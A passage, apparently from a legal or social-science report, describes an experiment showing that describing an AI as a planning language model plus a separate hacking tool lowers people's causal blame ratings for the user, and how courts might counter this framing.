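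Dividing the AI into parts also lowered the user's average causal rating, which was 51 among participants who read about a single system and 25 among those who read about a language model that planned the hacking and a separate tool that carried it out. The ratings didn't have to add up to 100, so the extra part did not force participants to lower the user's score. A deployer might therefore seem less responsible if its lawyers described the product as a long chain of components. A judge could limit this effect by asking the jury separate questions about what each company knew, what it could have tested and what it could have changed.
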